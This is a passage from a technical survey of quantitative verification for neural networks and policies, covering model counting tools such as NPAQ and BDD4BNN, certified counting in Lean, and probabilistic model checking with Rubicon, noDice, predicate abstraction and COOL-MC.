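If some inputs are more likely than others, a program can turn the weights into extra variables and then count as before. In the robot example, a ten-sided die can represent each sensor, with sensor 1 firing on nine faces, sensor 2 on eight and sensor 3 on seven. The three dice have 1,000 equally likely outcomes, and the robot drives on in 6 + 54 + 24 + 14 = 98 of them, so the violation probability is 0.098. An approximate counter with ε = 0.8 would return a count between 55 and 176, or a probability between 0.055 and 0.176, at least 80 per cent of the time.

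DeWeight, a method that Jeffrey Dudek, Dror Fried and Kuldeep Meel published in 2020, reduces weighted counting to ordinary counting in this way and passes the result to an approximate counter. The reduction makes the formula larger. A ten-sided die takes four binary variables and a rule that excludes six of their 16 settings, so a device with 100 sensors would need 400 extra variables, with one die per sensor. Probabilities with more digits need more variables.

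### Counting a network's errors with NPAQ

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presented NPAQ, the first tool to give guarantees of this kind for neural networks. NPAQ handles binarized networks and treats all inputs as equally likely. It encodes the network and the property as clauses, then runs the approximate counter ApproxMC3 on them.

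The clauses must preserve the number of solutions, which yes-or-no verification does not require. NPAQ translates each neuron's rule, "at least k of these literals are true", into a small sorting circuit that moves the true values to the front, so the rule holds exactly when the k-th output is true. For the rule that sensors 1 and 3 must both fire, the clauses allow one of the circuit's outputs to be either true or false, so the formula has two models even though only one setting of the two sensors satisfies the rule. NPAQ avoids this double counting by counting distinct input settings instead of all the models, a variant called projected model counting.

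Baluta and colleagues trained 84 networks, with up to 53,010 parameters, to classify 10-by-10-pixel images of digits or predict income from census records with 66 binary features. The smallest networks had one hidden layer of 100 neurons or two of 50 and 20, and the largest had layers of 200, 100 and 100. From these networks they derived 1,056 formulas, some with millions of clauses. NPAQ solved 1,025 of the formulas within 24 hours each. Of the 31 it failed to solve, 27 came from the largest design.

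Some of these formulas had far more free inputs than the 36 that BDD4BNN managed over a full input space. One group, with 96 free pixels, concerned trojan attacks, in which someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain fixed pattern. NPAQ returned a count for every network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, and failed only on 5 of the 15 formulas for the largest design. For one network, the attack worked on 73 per cent of test images containing the pattern but on only about 14 per cent of all possible images containing it. Nearly all of those possible images look like noise, as do those behind the robustness averages for digit networks.

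The census results also show how accurate the estimates were. For each of four networks and each of three attributes (marital status, gender and race), NPAQ separately estimated how often changing the attribute would leave the predicted income the same, raise it or lower it. The three true shares must add up to 100 per cent, and the estimates add up to between 98.4 and 103.1 per cent in all twelve cases, although a factor of 1.8 would have allowed much larger discrepancies. Errors can cancel in a sum, but Baluta and colleagues also repeated three of the counts with ε = 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the results changed by less than 10 per cent. Each count took between 3 and 9 hours at the stricter setting, compared with about 20 minutes at ε = 0.8.

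### An exact tool disagrees

Zhang and colleagues compared NPAQ with the exact tool BDD4BNN on four networks. For each network, they took ten images and counted the misclassified images within two, three or four pixel flips of each. NPAQ ran with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. BDD4BNN finished all 120 cases and NPAQ finished 115. BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast. The table gives average times in seconds.

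| Inputs | Hidden layers | NPAQ, 2 flips | BDD4BNN, 2 flips | NPAQ, 4 flips | BDD4BNN, 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 271 | 0.65 | 3,862 | 662 |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 188 | 0.14 | 1,862 | 45 |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 363 | 2.0 | 9,008 | 1,505 |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 3,831 | 5.5 | 7,979 | 6.4 |

BDD4BNN's lead over NPAQ shrinks quickly on the 100-input networks as more flips are allowed. For the network with one hidden layer, going from two flips to four multiplied NPAQ's time by 14 and BDD4BNN's by about a thousand. The 1,340-fold speed-up also comes from a tiny problem. Only 5,051 images lie within two flips of a 100-pixel image, and about 4.1 million within four, so running the network on each of them would probably have been faster than either tool. The next largest speed-up, 1,250-fold, is more impressive because about 16 billion images lie within four flips of a 784-pixel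 image.

Only 89 of NPAQ's 115 estimates (77 per cent) were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count, below the guaranteed 80 per cent. Of the rest, 19 were too high and 7 were too low.

On its own, this shortfall could easily be chance. A tool that succeeded exactly 80 per cent of the time would average 92 successes in 115 attempts, and 89 is well within the normal variation. But according to other results in the same paper, 36 of the 115 regions contained no misclassified images. A correct solver cannot find a violation that doesn't exist, so the estimates for those regions should all have been right. If they were, 26 of the other 79 were wrong, about a third. With a true error rate of 20 per cent, this many errors would occur less than once in a hundred such comparisons. The census results also suggest that NPAQ is normally accurate to within a few per cent, so this many errors of more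 than 80 per cent point to a mistake somewhere.

The mistake could be in either NPAQ or BDD4BNN. Zhang and colleagues report that, for the network with layers of 100 and 50, an average of 97 per cent of the images within four flips of an input image were misclassified. But their analysis of safe distances implies that the share was at most 3 per cent for four of the ten input images, so the average cannot be above 68 per cent. Either someone copied a figure incorrectly or BDD4BNN miscounted. If BDD4BNN miscounted, some of the NPAQ estimates that were judged wrong may have been correct.

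The tools may also have counted slightly different things. If two classes have equal scores, NPAQ's formula lets both win, while BDD4BNN chooses the first. Such ties should be rare, though, in networks with real-valued biases. Running the networks on every image in a few of the regions where the counts differ would show which tool was wrong, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

An approximate counter's guarantee is a theorem about its algorithm, so it doesn't cover programming errors or a faulty translation of the network. BDD4BNN's claim to be exact has the same limitation, and an exact tool with a bug may be more misleading because it reports no margin of error.

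### Neurons without clauses

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) address speed and trust in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. They point out that tools in the annual competitions for neural network verification have repeatedly given wrong answers. Their tools produce, with each answer, a certificate that a separate program can check.

The speed comes from a solver that stores each neuron as a single rule, "y is true exactly when at least k of these n literals are true", instead of translating it into many clauses with extra variables. For each neuron, the solver tracks how many literals are known to be true and how many are undecided. These two counts are enough to determine what the rule implies. Suppose the solver is searching for a case in which the robot drives on, and it has set sensor 1 to firing. Two firing sensors would stop the robot, so the solver immediately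 sets sensors 2 and 3 to silent. It handles parity constraints separately, by the elimination method used for systems of linear equations.

Yang and colleagues tested their counter on the 960 robustness formulas from the NPAQ study, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. In this first comparison, none of the tools had to produce certificates.

| Counter | Kind of count | Form of the neurons | Formulas counted |
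|---|---|---|---|
| PBCount | exact | linear inequalities | 0 |
| Ganak | exact | clauses | 424 |
| ApproxMC | approximate | clauses | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | approximate | linear inequalities | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | approximate | neurons | 868 |

Approximation made the biggest difference, since ApproxMC counted 346 more formulas than Ganak from the same kind of input. Storing neurons directly added another 98. None of these formulas covers more than about 75 million images, so a program that ran the network on a million images per second could count any of them exactly in about 75 seconds. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing counters, but none of its problems requires one. It excludes the formulas with 66 or 96 free inputs, which no program could count by checking every input one by one.

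### What a certified count certifies

The certified counts of Yang and colleagues are approximate, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the same settings as NPAQ. The new tools produced and checked certificates for 827 of the 960 formulas, which is the 86 per cent reported in the abstract. The baseline, a certified counter that uses clauses, did so for 41, or 4 per cent. It had counted 663 formulas, but its certificates had to record the value of every extra variable in every model it listed, and most became too large to check in time. The 218-fold speed-up is an average over the formulas that both approaches certified, which are at most 41 of the 960.

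For each trial, a certificate contains the number of parity constraints and the models that the solver found in the cell. The checker confirms that these are models and requires a proof that the cell contains no others. A program verifies each step of that proof, and the program has its own computer-checked proof of correctness, down to its machine code. Another computer-checked proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, establishes the (ε, δ) guarantee.

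The guarantee depends on the parity constraints being drawn at random, which no certificate can prove. Someone could try many random seeds, keep the most favourable result, and still present a valid certificate. Even with honest randomness, an estimate with a valid certificate can be outside the promised range, because the certificate only shows that the program carried out the procedure correctly. If errors were as frequent as the guarantee allows, about 165 of the 827 certified counts would be off by more than a factor of 1.8.

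A certified count of zero, by contrast, involves no chance, because it rests on a proof that the formula has no models. The benchmark contains 125 formulas with no models, and Yang and colleagues certified 124 of them in a separate experiment with a limit of 500 seconds for each tool. A leading clause-based solver certified 77. For these 124 regions, the violation probability is exactly zero under every distribution.

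Running the benchmark through the certification tools also revealed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output is false, the solver reverses the neuron's literals so that it can keep using an "at least k" rule. The program did not update its record of which literals it was watching, so it derived wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues describe the bug as hard to find by conventional testing.

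### Proving that a circuit equals its formula

A certificate for an exact count must show that the compiled circuit has the same models as the formula. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) presents CPOG, a proof format for doing this. A program translates a circuit produced by d4 into CPOG and adds a proof, which a checker verifies.

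The proof has to cover both directions. The robot's stopping rule, (A OR B) AND (A OR C) AND (B OR C), compiles to

(A AND (B OR (¬B AND C))) OR (¬A AND B AND C).

Suppose a faulty compiler drops the last part, ¬A AND B AND C. The smaller circuit is still deterministic and decomposable, and every row that makes it true also satisfies the stopping rule. But it leaves out the row in which only sensors 2 and 3 fire, so it gives a stopping probability of 0.846 instead of 0.902. The proof that the formula implies the circuit fails at this row. If a compiler instead adds rows that don't belong, the proof that the circuit implies the formula fails.

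Most steps of these proofs are simple. For example, to show that the correct circuit implies the clause A OR B, the proof assumes that A and B are both false, meaning sensors 1 and 2 are both silent. The first part of the circuit can be true only if A is true, and the second only if B is true, so both parts are false and the circuit cannot be true. The checker also confirms that every AND is decomposable, and it requires a short proof that every OR is deterministic.

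Bryant and colleagues used Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, to prove the method correct and to write and verify a checker and a counter. The counter handles weights, so it can produce an exact violation probability for independent inputs with unequal probabilities. d4 and the program that writes the proofs don't have to be free of bugs, because the checker will reject a wrong circuit.

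Their work also shows how easily a checking method can be wrong. The earlier certifying compiler by Capelli, Lagniez and Marquis relied on a program that checks the proofs of satisfiability solvers. Such a program may accept a new clause that removes some models, as long as at least one remains. For example, the formula A OR C has six models over the variables A, B and C. Adding the clause B OR ¬C leaves only four, but the program allows it because setting B to true turns any excluded model into one that satisfies both clauses. The addition doesn't change whether a model exists, but it makes the count wrong. Bryant and colleagues confirmed that a faulty or malicious compiler could use this gap to get a wrong circuit accepted. They found a similar gap in their own rules while proving them correct in Lean.

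### From certificates to theorems

The verified checker reads a formula from a file and prints a number. Fichte and Szeider's *count-catcher* (2026) turns such certificates into Lean theorems stating that a formula has exactly N models, so mathematicians can use the count in a larger proof. The most demanding example is a proof that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8-by-8 grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. The proof combines 737 certified counts from 7.9 terabytes of certificates and took about 90 hours to check.

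Fichte and Szeider also tested the tool on 180 formulas from the 2022 Model Counting Competition. d4 compiled 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each, and 96 of those became theorems. Most of the other 27 failed because generating the certificate took too much time or memory. For the 96 that succeeded, the median time was 3.5 seconds for d4, 30.3 seconds for generating the certificate and 15.7 seconds for Lean, so proving a count usually takes much longer than computing it.

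CPOG also has a faster checker, written in C without a correctness proof. Fichte and Szeider found that it reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates. In one case it printed 8,281,581,627,129,036,755, where the last six digits should have been 350,099. An error this small would not affect a decision about safety. The error came from a single faulty line that discarded remainders in a division, and nothing in the output revealed it. The verified checker gave the correct count every time. Fichte and Szeider found that its correctness proof depended on two unproved lemmas in a library, and they proved both.

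Users still have to trust Lean's core, its compiler and the code that supports compiled programs. Fichte and Szeider's tool also doesn't support weighted counts yet. For probabilities that are simple fractions, the dice conversion could avoid the need for them by using ordinary counts, such as 98 violations in 1,000 outcomes.

### The step from network to formula

All of these certificates start from a formula. If the formula misdescribes the network or the safety property, a checker will still accept a count that is correct for that formula. It also won't detect errors in the sensor probabilities, which enter as weights or extra variables.

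Fichte and Szeider close this gap for mathematical objects. In their Latin square example, the user defines the squares in Lean and proves that they correspond one-to-one to the formula's models. The proof and related definitions took 983 lines. For a policy, an engineer would have to define the network's function and the safety property in Lean, then prove that the violating inputs correspond one-to-one to the models. The arithmetic of binarized networks should make this easier than for other networks, provided that the device uses the same whole-number thresholds as the formula. Neither Yang and colleagues, Bryant and colleagues nor Fichte and Szeider proved such a correspondence for a neural network or produced a certified exact count for one, apart from the counts of zero.

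Mistakes in this step can be hard to notice. Baluta and colleagues define their robustness property as a change of at most k pixels, but their percentages for k = 3 match the number of images that differ in exactly three pixels (161,700), not the number that differ in at most three (166,751). The difference is small here, but a certificate would not have revealed it, because both versions are legitimate formulas.

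Comparing the count with a complete listing on small cases takes less work than a full proof. Fichte and Szeider did this for their checker with more than twelve million generated certificates, many deliberately damaged, and it accepted only those with the right count. For a policy, an engineer could fix all but twenty inputs, run the installed network on the million or so remaining cases, and check whether the number of violations matches the count from the formula.

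## How is the probability of a violation over many steps computed?

The counts in the last sections describe single decisions. Whether a wrong decision does any harm often depends on what happens next, so the probability of a violation during a run depends on how the policy and its environment interact from step to step. Probabilistic model checkers usually calculate this probability by keeping a number for every state the system can be in. Knowledge compilation instead describes every path to a violation in one formula and compiles that formula.

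### From a policy to a Markov chain

The environment model for these calculations is usually a Markov decision process (MDP). For each state s and each action a available there, it gives the probability Tr(s, a, s′) of moving to each possible next state s′. Once a policy π fixes the action π(s) in every state, the result is a Markov chain that moves from s to s′ with probability Tr(s, π(s), s′).

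*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates MDPs with a toy model of medical treatment. In the first state, treatment 0 saves the patient with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads to a second state. Treatment 1 leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death. In the second state, the patient survives with probability 0.8. A policy that starts with treatment 0 gives a Markov chain in which the patient dies with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the policy starts with treatment 1, the probability of death is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

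For the robot, suppose it is approaching an obstacle and reads its sensors at every step. It misses the obstacle with probability q = 0.098 each time. One miss does no harm, but two in a row cause a collision. The Markov chain has three states: "clear", where the robot has just started or has just detected the obstacle, "one miss", and "collision". Let xᵢ be the probability of a collision within i steps from "clear", and yᵢ the same probability from "one miss". Both are 0 when no steps are left. Otherwise,

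xᵢ₊₁ = q yᵢ + (1 − q) xᵢ

yᵢ₊₁ = q + (1 − q) xᵢ

| Steps left | Collision probability from "clear" | Collision probability from "one miss" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | q = 0.098 |
| 2 | q² = 0.0096 | q = 0.098 |
| 3 | q² + (1 − q)q² = 0.0183 | q + (1 − q)q² = 0.1067 |

Over three steps, the violation probability is therefore q²(2 − q), or about 0.0183, assuming that the readings at different steps are independent. In the fog example, the robot misses an obstacle with probability 0.2. If the fog changes completely between readings, the formula gives a collision probability of 0.072. If the fog stays the same throughout, the robot misses either every time or never, so the collision probability is 0.2. A Markov chain can describe lasting fog only if the fog is part of the state, and every such addition multiplies the number of states.

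When there is no time limit, the equations no longer depend on the step number and become a linear system with one unknown per state. In the general form given by Salmani and Derkinderen, the unknown is 1 for a state that violates the property and 0 for a state from which no violation can follow. For any other state, it is the average of the unknowns of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For the robot, the system is x = qy + (1 − q)x and y = q + (1 − q)x, whose solution is x = y = 1. If the robot faces the obstacle for ever, it is certain to collide eventually, after about 114 steps on average.

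In a more realistic model, the encounter can end. Suppose the obstacle moves away with probability ½ each time the robot detects it. The equations become x = qy + ½(1 − q)x and y = q + ½(1 − q)x, which give x ≈ 0.0190. The rule that assigns 0 to harmless states is needed here because the state "encounter over" leads only to itself, so its averaging equation would be z = z, which any number satisfies.

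Users of model checkers usually state such properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, P≤0.01(◊ collision) means that the probability of ever colliding is at most 0.01, and P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) means that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its goal without colliding first.

### The same run as a formula

Let Mᵢ be true if the robot misses the obstacle at step i. A collision happens within three steps if (M₁ AND M₂) OR (M₂ AND M₃) is true. Both parts are true if the robot misses three times, so this OR is not deterministic. An equivalent formula with a deterministic OR is

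(M₁ AND M₂) OR (¬M₁ AND M₂ AND M₃),

and its weighted count is q² + (1 − q)q², the same 0.0183 as before.

Each Mᵢ stands for the robot's violation formula applied to the three sensor readings at step i, so the full formula has nine variables and its truth table has 512 rows. A BDD that tests the readings in time order needs only 16 tests, because it uses the robot's four-test diagram once at the first step, twice at the second and once at the third. Each further step adds eight tests, so ten steps take 72, while the truth table would have more than a billion rows. The diagram grows this slowly because the only information it carries from one step to the next is whether the last reading was a miss.

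Holtzen, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference*, give a general bound of this kind. If each step involves m coin tosses and the chain has |S| states, a BDD for h steps, with its variables in time order, has at most h × 2|S| × m × 2ᵐ nodes. For ten steps of the robot, the bound is 1,440 nodes. The BDD's size grows at most linearly with the number of steps, although the time to build it can grow faster.

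### Paths instead of states

The number of states is a serious problem for model checkers when a system has many parts. In the main example of Holtzen and colleagues, each of n factories is either on strike or not, with its own daily probabilities of starting and ending a strike. The goal is to compute the probability that all the factories are on strike at once within ten days. With 15 factories there are 32,768 joint states, and any of them can follow any other, so a complete table of transitions has about a billion entries.

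Model checkers can compress such tables into algebraic decision diagrams (ADDs), which are like BDDs but end in numbers instead of true or false. An ADD needs a separate endpoint for each distinct number. Because the factories all have different probabilities, almost every combination of strikes has a different probability, and the ADD for ten factories had 1.9 million nodes. Two leading model checkers, Storm and Prism, could not handle more than 15 factories.

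Yet for a single day, if no factory is on strike at the start, the answer is the product of the n probabilities of starting a strike. Rubicon, a tool by Holtzen and colleagues, uses this kind of structure. It translates a model written for Prism into Dice, a probabilistic programming language in which every random event is a series of coin tosses. Dice gives each toss at each step a logical variable, compiles the condition "the target is reached within h steps" into a BDD, and computes the weighted count. The probabilities are now weights on the tests instead of endpoints of the diagram, so the system has about 4n different numbers instead of 2ⁿ. Rubicon could analyse systems with about ten times as many states as the other tools.

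The factories are an ideal case because they are independent, but Rubicon kept its advantage when Holtzen and colleagues made every factory's strikes depend on shared weather. They also tested a protocol in which networked computers toss coins until they reach a stable arrangement. If all the coins have the same bias, the model is highly symmetrical and ADDs work well. When each computer had a different bias, Storm's ADD engine failed for 17 and 19 computers, but Rubicon and Storm's second engine, which stores every state separately, were unaffected. The second engine took longer than Rubicon to build its model but then needed little time for each extra step, so it was better for long runs. In a model of eight queues, Rubicon was faster than this engine only for runs of up to about ten steps.

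Rubicon did clearly worse than Storm on several standard benchmarks. For one setting of a protocol that resends lost messages, Rubicon took 16.7 seconds to analyse 40 steps, while Storm's ADD engine took 1.2 seconds and its explicit engine took less than 0.1 seconds. Rubicon's finished diagram had only 209 nodes, so it must have spent nearly all its time building the diagram. Holtzen and colleagues also describe Rubicon as uncompetitive on three other benchmarks.

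The compiled diagram can also be reused with new strike probabilities. For 15 factories over 15 days, compilation took about 40 seconds, and evaluating the diagram for a new set of probabilities took about a tenth of that time or less. Storm can compute a formula with unknown probabilities too, but it did not finish within 30 minutes for any of the four models in this test.

### What loops do to a circuit

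Salmani and Derkinderen relate the two approaches by proving that a program can translate any Markov chain without loops, including one with unknown probabilities, into an arithmetic circuit, which consists of additions and multiplications. Each state becomes an addition, and each possible move becomes a multiplication of the move's probability by the value of the next state. For the robot's three steps, unrolling the chain removes the loops by giving "clear" and "one miss" a separate copy for each number of steps left. The circuit then performs the same calculations as the table above. A compiler can do better than this direct translation when it finds parts of the formula that are independent or identical.

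The theorem excludes chains in which a path can pass through states with contradictory labels, such as "collision" and "no collision". To compute the probability of a collision, the program gives the label "collision" weight 1 and "no collision" weight 0. If the user labelled the earlier states "no collision", every path through them would get weight 0, including those that end in a collision.

The translation also works in the other direction for circuits whose weights behave like probabilities. A circuit can multiply the results for two independent parts directly, while a Markov chain has to go through them one after the other. Model checkers can avoid some of this extra work by merging states that have the same future. If the sensor readings are part of the state, the robot's chain has 17 states: eight readings, each with or without a previous miss, and the collision. To compute the collision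 probability, a model checker can merge these into the three states used above.

Loops are a real difference, because a gate in a circuit cannot use its own value as an input. Suppose the obstacle moves away with probability r after each detection. Without a time limit, solving the linear system gives

x = q² / (1 − (1 − q²)(1 − r)).

This formula contains a division, but a circuit only adds and multiplies, so it can only produce polynomials such as q²(2 − q). A circuit can therefore compute the violation probability from q and r for any fixed number of steps, but not for unlimited time.

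Unrolling a finite number of steps can still give sound bounds on the probability that a violation ever occurs. Holtzen and colleagues use the probability of a violation within h steps as the lower bound. For the upper bound, they subtract from 1 the probability of reaching, within h steps, a state from which no violation can follow. For the robot with r = ½, ten steps give bounds of 0.0189 and 0.0209, and 20 steps give bounds less than 0.00001 apart. If the obstacle never moves away, a violation can follow from every state, so the upper bound stays at 1 however large h is.

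### Choices without probabilities

An environment can also contain events to which nobody can assign a probability, such as another person's decisions. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Suppose that someone may cover the robot's first sensor during one of the three steps, which raises the probability of a miss at that step to 0.44. The probability of a collision rises from 0.018 to 0.048 if they cover it at the first or third step, and to 0.082 if they cover it at the second. A cautious engineer would use 0.082, the maximum over all the choices. Weighted model counting cannot directly express nondeterminism, because every literal needs a weight.

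*noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) extends Dice to handle them. In its example, a plane is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The vehicle can be to the left of the runway, on it, or to the right. At each step, it moves on with probability 0.5 or 0.75, depending on which speed its driver chooses. A sensor reports the correct position 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three positions at random. If the sensor reports left, runway and right in turn, noDice computes a probability of at most about 3.6 per cent that the vehicle is still on the runway, whatever the driver did.

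noDice first compiles the program as Dice would, treating the driver's choices like coin tosses. It then turns the decision diagram into a small MDP. A test of a coin becomes a random branch, and a test of a choice becomes a branch that the driver controls. A recently developed algorithm, which works quickly on MDPs without loops, then finds the maximum probability to an accuracy of 10⁻⁶. The table compares noDice with Storm on models of the same problems.

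| Problem | States in Storm's model | noDice | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway with 45 positions | 1.0 million | 1.5 s | 8.7 s |
| Collecting 10 coupons | 4.8 million | 7.4 s | 26 s |
| Logic puzzle, half of 40 variables chosen | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 20 s | over 20 min |
| Alarm system (Bayesian network) | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 162 s | 5.2 s |
| Packet forwarding, largest case | 60,000 | 67 s | 0.08 s |
| Contract exchange, largest case | 500,000 | 234 s | 0.33 s |

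Gürtler and Kaminski conclude that compilation works best when a state consists of many variables. Packet forwarding needs only two variables, the packet's status and the number of rounds left, so Storm has few states to list and noDice spends its time compiling a long program for little benefit. They do not explain why the alarm network is an exception. noDice also needs programs with no loops, or with loops that repeat a fixed number of times, so it has the same difficulty as Rubicon with unlimited time.

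Computing the best achievable value also requires making each decision using only the information available at the time. In *Scaling Optimization over Uncertainty via Compilation*, Cho, Gouwar and Holtzen (2025) consider whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 10 per cent. Taking it is worth 10 points if it rains and −5 if it doesn't, while leaving it is worth −100 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The averages are −3.5 for taking it and −10 for leaving it, so the best achievable value is −3.5. A single upward pass through a circuit may take the maximum separately for rain and for no rain, which gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. That would be correct only for someone who decides after seeing the weather. Testing all the decisions before any random events avoids this error but can make the diagram far larger. Cho and colleagues instead leave the order free, compute upper bounds on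 the value of partly fixed plans, and discard plans that cannot be the best.

In noDice, each choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, including events the driver could not have seen. This makes the maximum probability of a violation a cautious estimate for safety analysis, because a driver who knows less cannot exceed it.

### Neural policies in standard model checkers

None of the experiments with Rubicon or noDice included a neural network. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) tests trained neural policies on three kinds of planning task with random accidents. In the first, the policy stacks blocks that may fall onto the table, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks lie there. In the second, it slides puzzle tiles, which may slip into forbidden positions. In the third, it directs a truck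 that may drop a package if it carries more than one. The states in all three tasks consist of whole numbers.

The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. They used ReLU activation, which outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise, so they were not binarized. Some policies took the cost of moves into account, and some had a filter that removed impossible actions before the policy chose. There were 32 combinations of task and policy. For each, the aim was to find the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, assuming the worst permitted starting state and the worst outcome of any open choices. Each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

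Vinzent and colleagues compared their method with five established model checkers: Storm, Prism, Modest, ePMC and PET. They wrote each network as an additional part of the system that computes the neurons' values before every action. Three of the tools do not accept real-valued variables, so they rounded the numbers for these tools, which can change the policy. In Storm and Prism, they tried both explicit engines and engines based on decision diagrams. Every configuration ran out of time or memory on every combination of task and policy, except that Storm's explicit engine solved a task with six blocks and a 16-neuron policy in 180 seconds.

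This is strong evidence that one cannot simply write a neural network into a standard model checker, but weaker evidence about compilation in general, because the decision-diagram engines represent states and transitions, as in the factory example, while Rubicon represents paths. Vinzent and colleagues also describe their encodings as straightforward and did not try a compiler made for neural networks. However, the binarized networks in the BDD4BNN study were already hard to compile when their layers were wide, and a policy with full-precision weights would probably be harder.

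### Grouping states with predicates

Vinzent and colleagues propose a method that groups states by predicates, which are conditions on the state such as x + y ≤ 1. The program treats all states that satisfy the same predicates as one abstract state, rather than listing them individually. It then uses a solver for neural networks, rather than a diagram of the network, to find which moves are possible. A move is possible if at least one real state in the group makes it when the policy chooses the action. The abstract system may use any of these moves, so it can do everything the real system can and usually more. Its maximum violation probability is therefore an upper bound on the real one.

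Suppose the robot's only predicate is "there has been a collision". The states "clear" and "one miss" then form a single group. From one of these states, the robot has a probability of 0.098 of colliding at the next step, so the abstract robot can collide with that probability at every step. Over three steps, this gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.902³, or about 0.27, almost fifteen times the true value of 0.0183.

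To improve the bound, the program checks whether the real system can follow the most probable abstract paths to a violation. The robot's abstract path "collision at the first step" is impossible, since the real robot starts in "clear". The program then adds a predicate that separates the states it had wrongly treated alike, here "the last reading was a miss", and repeats the calculation. In this tiny case, one new predicate is enough to give the exact value.

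With a neural policy, a path can be impossible because the network would choose a different action along the way. Several paths can also be possible individually but only from different starting states, so their probabilities do not add up to the risk of any single run. When the solver confirms that a set of paths is possible from the same starting state, their total probability is a lower bound on the probability of a violation.

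Because the number of states is finite, adding enough predicates would eventually give the exact value. But by then the abstract system could be as large as the real one, which was too large to list in these tasks. The program therefore stops when the bounds are at most 0.05 apart, which it achieved in 16 of the 32 combinations. The table shows the six in which the result was not close to 1, all of which used policies without the filter.

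| Task | Takes move costs into account | Neurons per layer | Bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | no | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | no | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | no | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 4 blocks | yes | 16 | 0.34 to 0.36 | 44 s |
| 4 blocks | yes | 32 | 0.27 to 0.28 | 1,145 s |
| 6 blocks | no | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |

In the other ten completed cases, the probability of a violation was at least 0.95. These results are useful because they prove that the policies are dangerous from at least one permitted starting state. But the lowest upper bound in the study is 0.19, so the experiments do not show how the method performs on policies that are safe enough to use.

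Of the 16 unfinished cases, five had upper and lower bounds less than 0.3 apart. Ten had an upper bound of 1 and a lower bound of 0.1, including all four truck policies and most of the puzzle policies. The program often spent most of its time checking paths. In eight cases it had to collect more than 10,000 paths, and six of these ran out of time or memory. Policies with the filter were especially difficult, and nine of the 13 did not finish. On the one task that Storm also solved, predicate abstraction took less than 80 seconds, under half of Storm's time.

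Checking whether the risk is below a given limit is sometimes faster than computing the full bounds. For the table's 32-neuron policy that takes costs into account, the program needed 399 seconds to prove that the risk is at most 0.5 and 1,145 seconds to compute the full bounds.

### Running the network once per state

*COOL-MC* (2022) presents a tool that runs the policy on one state at a time while Storm builds the Markov chain, so the model checker does not have to represent the network. Starting with the initial state, the tool gets an action from the network and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear, so states that the policy never reaches take up no memory. Storm then computes the violation probability on this chain.

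Each state requires only one run of the network, so large networks are not much of an obstacle. One *COOL-MC* (2026) paper verifies a policy for managing stocks of blood platelets whose network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons, far wider than those in the predicate-abstraction study. Another *COOL-MC* (2026) paper applies the same method to a policy for maintaining a group of bridges. The limit is memory, which has to hold all the states the policy can reach. Vinzent and colleagues did not include COOL-MC in their comparison. Their tasks also allow many starting states, while COOL-MC starts from one.

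Gross used the tool on a model of sepsis treatment that other researchers had derived from about 17,000 patient records. The policy receives 47 measurements and chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It achieved the highest survival probability possible in the model. But further analysis showed that it relied mainly on earlier doses rather than on the patient's changing condition, so it might fail on patients who differ from those in the data. The survival probability alone would not have revealed this, because it is correct only as a statement about the model.

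A later paper, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), uses the tool to check policies made without training. A language model writes all the weights of a small network directly, and Storm computes the probability that the resulting policy meets a requirement. In all 18 runs of the main experiment, on three environments, the first version of the policy achieved the best possible probability. A harder safety requirement about fuel reserves shows why the check is needed. In one run, the language model edited the network to match a list of optimal actions more closely, and the network then agreed with the list in 98.4 per cent of states but no longer met the requirement. After receiving Storm's result, the language model repaired the network in one round.

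Storm solves the equations numerically, so its answer can differ slightly from the true value. The answer also depends on how COOL-MC treats the policy. If the network picks an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order, so the result holds only for a system that does the same.

COOL-MC's original method uses only the most probable action in each state, so it would treat a policy that brakes nine times out of ten as if it always braked. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a method that gives precise results for policies that choose their actions at random. It also compares the method with checking the whole MDP, which gives only bounds over all possible policies and runs out of memory sooner.

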